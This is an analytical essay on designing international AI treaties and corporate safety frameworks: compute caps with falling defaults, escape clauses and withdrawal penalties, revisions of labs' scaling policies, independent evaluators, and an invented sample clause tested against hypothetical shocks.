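In a hypothetical agreement, two governments have capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and either can veto a change. The cautious government wants to lower the cap to 10²³, and the eager one wants to raise it to 10²⁵. The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year.

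| If they fail to agree | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Equivalent cap at signing (FLOP) | Who benefits from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap stays as it is | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | The eager government |
| The agreement expires | None | None | The eager government, even more |
| The cap falls tenfold a year | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | Neither, in terms of capability |

In the first case, the eager government gets everything it wanted within a year without having to persuade the other. In the last, both governments keep the bargain they signed unless one persuades the other to change it. A cap that falls on a schedule is therefore the most neutral of these defaults, even though it looks the strictest.

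The schedule depends on a forecast. If algorithms improved only twofold in a year, a tenfold reduction in the cap would make it five times as strict as the parties intended. They could limit the error by tying each reduction to measured progress. For example, a technical body could retrain a standard model every six months and report how much less compute it needs. The body's figure would apply unless both governments rejected it. The governments would then argue about the measurement instead of the cap, and evidence is more likely to settle that dispute, though each government would still try to influence the body.

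No default can be stricter than the parties will tolerate, because any of them can leave. If the cap fell so low that the eager government preferred a race to compliance, it would give notice and the agreement would end. The parties could discourage this by penalizing withdrawal, for instance by ending access to shared chips or markets. A party that depends on those benefits will accept a stricter default than one that can do without them.

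## How can an agreement be flexible without being emptied by its parties?

Any procedure for updating an agreement can also help a party that wants to weaken it. But if the terms are rigid, a party that cannot accept them may leave. Political scientists have studied this trade-off mostly in trade and arms treaties, and their models give some guidance on how much flexibility is too much.

### Learning from a limited term

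Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that want to cooperate but don't know how an agreement will divide the gains until they have lived under it. The less they know at the start, the more they gain from signing for a limited term and renegotiating afterwards. Noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, reduces this benefit. For example, a coffee exporter may blame its quota for a fall in income that was caused by a frost. If such accidents are common, the parties learn little from a few years under the agreement.

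Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also predicts that states will choose limited durations more often when they dislike risk, and less often when such durations are burdensome. A random sample of treaties supports these predictions. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes the sample as 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. One set of coders judged the problems the states faced, including how uncertain the future was, and another recorded each treaty's design. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on the same data, reports that over 80% of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. The sample is good evidence of what negotiators choose, but it can't show that agreements with end dates achieve more.

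The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is better evidence for limited terms. It set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. They could all accept a quota that lasted a few years, and they changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that period. Koremenos argues that the end date made the commitment more credible, because it was in every member's interest to keep it for a limited time.

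The coffee exporters still wanted a cartel each time a term ended. India needs a new Ganges treaty less than Bangladesh does, so a fixed term has led to delay there. An AI agreement would resemble the coffee cartel only if each major party feared a race more than it disliked the limits. Another serious problem is that a few years without a catastrophe would be little evidence of whether the limits had prevented one.

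### The price of an escape

Trade agreements usually have an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend an obligation without violating or leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask how large the penalty for using it should be. In their model, two countries first agree on the penalty and then set their trade barriers in every later period. Sometimes an unexpected shock, such as a surge of imports, makes domestic firms demand protection. The government can then accept the penalty, protect the firms for one period, and return to cooperation with its reputation intact.

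An example with invented numbers shows why the penalty for escaping needs to be moderate. Suppose future cooperation is worth 10 to a country. If the penalty is 1, the country will escape whenever the temptation exceeds 1, so the agreement will restrain it very little. If the penalty is 6, it will escape only under severe pressure. If the penalty is 12, it will never accept the penalty, because it would lose only 10 by abandoning the agreement. It will comply until the temptation exceeds 10 and then leave for good.

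The history of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, fits this reasoning. A country that used GATT's escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used the antidumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Some of those cases surely involved genuine dumping, so the difference in compensation isn't the whole explanation. But GATT's members also thought the clause was too burdensome. In the 1990s they abolished retaliation for the first three years of each use and banned one of the less burdensome alternatives.

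Arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses that let a state suspend its obligations temporarily, but most let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that arms treaties can do without escape clauses because governments face fewer sudden demands from voters and industry over arms control. AI's dangers resemble those of weapons, but large companies build it and would lobby hard against a limit that had become expensive, so an AI treaty may need an escape clause more than a missile treaty did.

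Copying the trade model directly would be a mistake, though. A tariff can end after a year, but an AI model trained during an escape still exists afterwards, so an AI escape clause would have to limit how far a party could go and who could use the resulting model. Countries in the trade model also set the penalty only once. As AI becomes more valuable, a fixed fine would shrink relative to what a party gains by escaping.

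### Promises that a company can rewrite

In their safety frameworks, AI companies publish promises about what they will do when their models reach certain capabilities. Unlike a treaty party, a company can usually change its framework without anyone else's consent. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members.

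Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of its revisions. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In October 2024 it doubled the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the faster schedule had led teams to test often rather than well. In May 2025 it stopped promising that its security level for more dangerous models would withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model that needed that level. Some revisions made the policy stricter, including one in April 2026 that let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

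The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In Version 3.0, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made no unconditional promise to follow the industry recommendations. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

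Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and asks how far this broke its promises. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments an error. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

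Anthropic's argument would be stronger if it had waited until one developer had paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, it escaped before the shock. The only penalty was damage to its reputation, which is hard to measure and may matter less to a company whose rivals have made weaker promises.

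OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revision let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But the company first had to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI began another rewrite, after its Astra model came close to the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed.

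Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, Google described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Like OpenAI, Google had a good reason for this caveat, since one company's safeguards can't protect the public from a careless competitor. But if every company's promise depends on the others', one careless company can release all of them from their promises.

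Under California's SB 53, a large developer that does not follow its published framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. If the developer changes the framework first, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Revision is therefore the easier way to escape a commitment, much as antidumping rules were under GATT. A longer notice period would make this harder. If a weaker version took effect only after six months, a company could not use it to release a finished model immediately.

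Companies also use their freedom to be more cautious. On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and could presumably end it the same way. The essay also proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI-driven AI research, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company would find it harder to change a legal limit than to end its own pause.

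### When a duty depends on rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's policy requires the company to delay a "highly capable" model in some cases, depending on what it knows about its competitors. A highly capable model is roughly one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| What Anthropic knows | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
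| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No required delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

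The situation in the last row is probably the most likely, and it carries the weakest duty. Suppose two companies would each accept a delay if the other did. If both have this clause and neither can see what the other is doing internally, neither has to delay, although both would have preferred to.

Mexico's promise to save extra Colorado River water was conditional too, taking effect only after the US states adopted their own plan. That condition worked because the plan was public, but a condition about a rival company's safeguards needs an observer both companies trust.

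### Who decides that a trigger has been met?

In 2026, OpenAI judged for itself whether its model Astra had met a trigger for stronger safeguards. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding required stronger safeguards, so OpenAI had reached a conclusion that placed a burden on itself.

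That is some evidence that a company can judge itself honestly. But outsiders would struggle to notice a case where it hadn't done so, and the company was rewriting the rule while applying it. The staff who make such judgments may also lack protection. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this.

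Anthropic has changed its definition of the threshold for automated AI research twice since February, in April and July. In July it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. That is a reasonable reading of a rule meant to catch runaway progress, and Anthropic admits the threshold has been difficult to define. But a company about to reach a threshold is badly placed to decide what it means. An agreement could require that any new definition take effect only after the next assessment.

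Outside assessors are one remedy. In October Anthropic gave company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools to six people from METR, the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the information behind its safety decisions, so it lets evaluators see that information and report their conclusions. The update says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially.

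*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). For the October assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

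Access of this kind can correct a company's public account. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that it was plausible AI had already done so.

OpenAI has made similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing the scope of the work, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

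Redaction is less of a problem for a trigger than for a scientific report. The parties need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an assessor can tell them without revealing how the model was trained. The public then has to trust the assessor, so there should be more than one. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If two teams ran the same test separately, a wrong verdict from one would be easier to spot.

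Delaying a finding could matter more than redacting it. If a company can hold back a finding for two months, it can finish training the model in question. An agreement could let the company keep the evidence confidential but require the assessor to report the verdict at once.

These assessors only report their findings, and the companies still decide what to do. An agreement could give the findings more force by treating a threshold as crossed when an assessor says so, unless the company persuades an appeals panel otherwise. Assessors could also help with duties that depend on what rivals do. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so with their consent it could tell each whether the other had strong safeguards without revealing the details.

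Two rival governments would probably not accept a private American nonprofit such as METR as judge. They would need a joint technical body and a rule for handling uncertain results. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, left open whether the pace had doubled. If a duty began at a doubling, the body would impose it on that evidence only if its rules let it act on a serious possibility rather than requiring certainty. The standard of proof may therefore matter as much as the choice of judge, and governments will find it easier to agree on that standard before they know whom it will favour.

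### Should negotiators wait?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks treaties made before a crisis are nearly impossible and advises advocates to prepare for agreements made in response to one. He argues that the United States wants little from other countries on AI governance, and that both it and China would find inspection of their most secret technology politically intolerable. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and they will keep changing their minds while they negotiate.

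The EU's AI Act, for example, began as technical consumer regulation, but once AI became politically important, heads of government reopened compromises that lower-level officials had reached, and the law nearly failed. Leicht expects the same to happen to a treaty signed early. He prefers narrow agreements such as the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which came long after everyone understood the danger of nuclear weapons. Countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

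Events in 2026 partly support Leicht. The White House Accord followed a series of testing incidents, and its text responds to them. But he acknowledges that waiting until everyone understands AI could mean acting far too late. He notes that leaders negotiating in haste after the First World War made grave mistakes at Versailles, and that the Iran deal didn't last either.

Waiting may also cause inspectors to lose the chance to verify an agreement. Suppose 1% of the world's AI chips escape tracking and the total stock grows 2.25-fold a year. After three years, the untracked stock is about 11 times as large. Each of those chips can also do more, because training becomes more efficient. Inspectors cannot easily reconstruct years of missing sales records, and nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread.

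Leicht's objections apply much more to limits than to preparation. A government can keep a register of large chip sales and decide later whether to show it to a rival. Engineers can test inspection equipment on their own country's data centres. Neither step requires the United States and China to agree about the risks, and both would make an agreement made in a crisis easier to verify. Leicht himself recommends having modular proposals ready for leaders to adopt quickly.

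The ozone treaties followed a similar order. States committed themselves to research in the 1985 Vienna Convention and accepted binding limits two years later in Montreal. Finke warns that AI advances too fast for this order and would set a limit during the research stage. That would be safer if governments would sign it. If they won't, registers and tested equipment are still worth having, because governments may have only weeks to negotiate in a crisis.

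### A sample clause and three shocks

The following clause is an invented example for an agreement between two governments, and nobody has proposed it. Its numbers illustrate how the parts interact.

| Part | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Measure | No model may take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to make, counting every stage of training and the work of other models that wrote its training data. |
| Trigger | The cap changes if a six-monthly test shows that training has become more efficient, or if a party's model beats the best score at signing by more than 10 points on an agreed capability index. |
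| Decider | A panel decides by majority. Each government names two members, and both must accept the chair. |
| Default | The cap is divided by any measured gain in efficiency. After a score trigger, training runs above a tenth of the cap stop while the panel sets a new one. If it has not done so in 30 days, the cap falls to a quarter and training may resume. |
| Cost of escape | For six months, a party may use up to three times the cap. It must switch off a tenth of its declared chips for a year and keep the resulting model under joint inspection. |

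The default of a quarter has a rough justification. At the recent pace, the leading models gain 10 points in about seven months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls to about a quarter of its starting level in those seven months.

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that needs only a thirtieth of the compute and keeps it secret. Until the next test, it can stay under the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement was signed. The panel then retrains its standard model with published methods, measures only a threefold gain, and lowers the cap to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the secret method, the laboratory can still train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP at signing, ten times what the parties intended.

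The laboratory's next model would probably score high enough to set off the other trigger, but by then the model would exist, so the clause would stop a second such model more reliably than the first. To do better, the parties would have to make developers show the panel their methods before each large run, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does with its list of approved techniques. Laboratories would strongly resist this because efficient methods are among their most valuable secrets.

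Developers could stop enlarging their pretraining runs and improve the later reinforcement learning stage instead. The efficiency test might then detect nothing if the panel's standard model goes through pretraining only. The score trigger would work better. In Kaplan's published capability scores, OpenAI's o1 was 15.5 points above GPT-4o, and o3 was higher still. If GPT-4o had been the best model at signing, o1 would have set off the trigger before o3 appeared.

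Suppose the panel fails to agree and the cap falls to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the cap counts every stage of training, the developer of a model already trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would not be allowed to train it any further, even briefly. The developer could still run it for longer on each problem, so the index would have to test models with as much computing power as a rich user might give them.

A company in a third country outside the agreement might train a model that is clearly better than anything the two parties have. The score trigger covers only the parties' own models, because otherwise the outsider's model would force them to stop training.

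If a party uses the escape clause to train with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over six months, it needs about 4,800 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. If it has declared 10 million such chips, it must switch off a million of them for a year in return. It loses far more computing than the training uses, so it has good reason not to use the clause over a minor threat. Because the share it must switch off is a fixed percentage, the number of idle chips also rises as the party installs more.

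Inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off, and the panel does not have to investigate the outsider or judge the party's motives. This is much easier than what Britain, France and the United States faced in 1938, when they had to assess Japan's secret battleships. The other party may escape too, on the same terms. After six months the old cap applies again, but both governments keep the models they trained, and the panel continues to inspect them.

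This escape clause works only if withdrawing from the agreement would hurt a party more than using the clause. If a party could withdraw on four months' notice without a penalty, as Finke proposes for extraordinary events, it would be foolish to switch off a million chips to use the clause. It would give notice and then train whatever it liked. Scher and colleagues propose stricter exit terms, under which a departing country would lose its large chip clusters. Those terms would make the escape clause the better option. The parties would therefore have to negotiate the terms of escape and withdrawal together.
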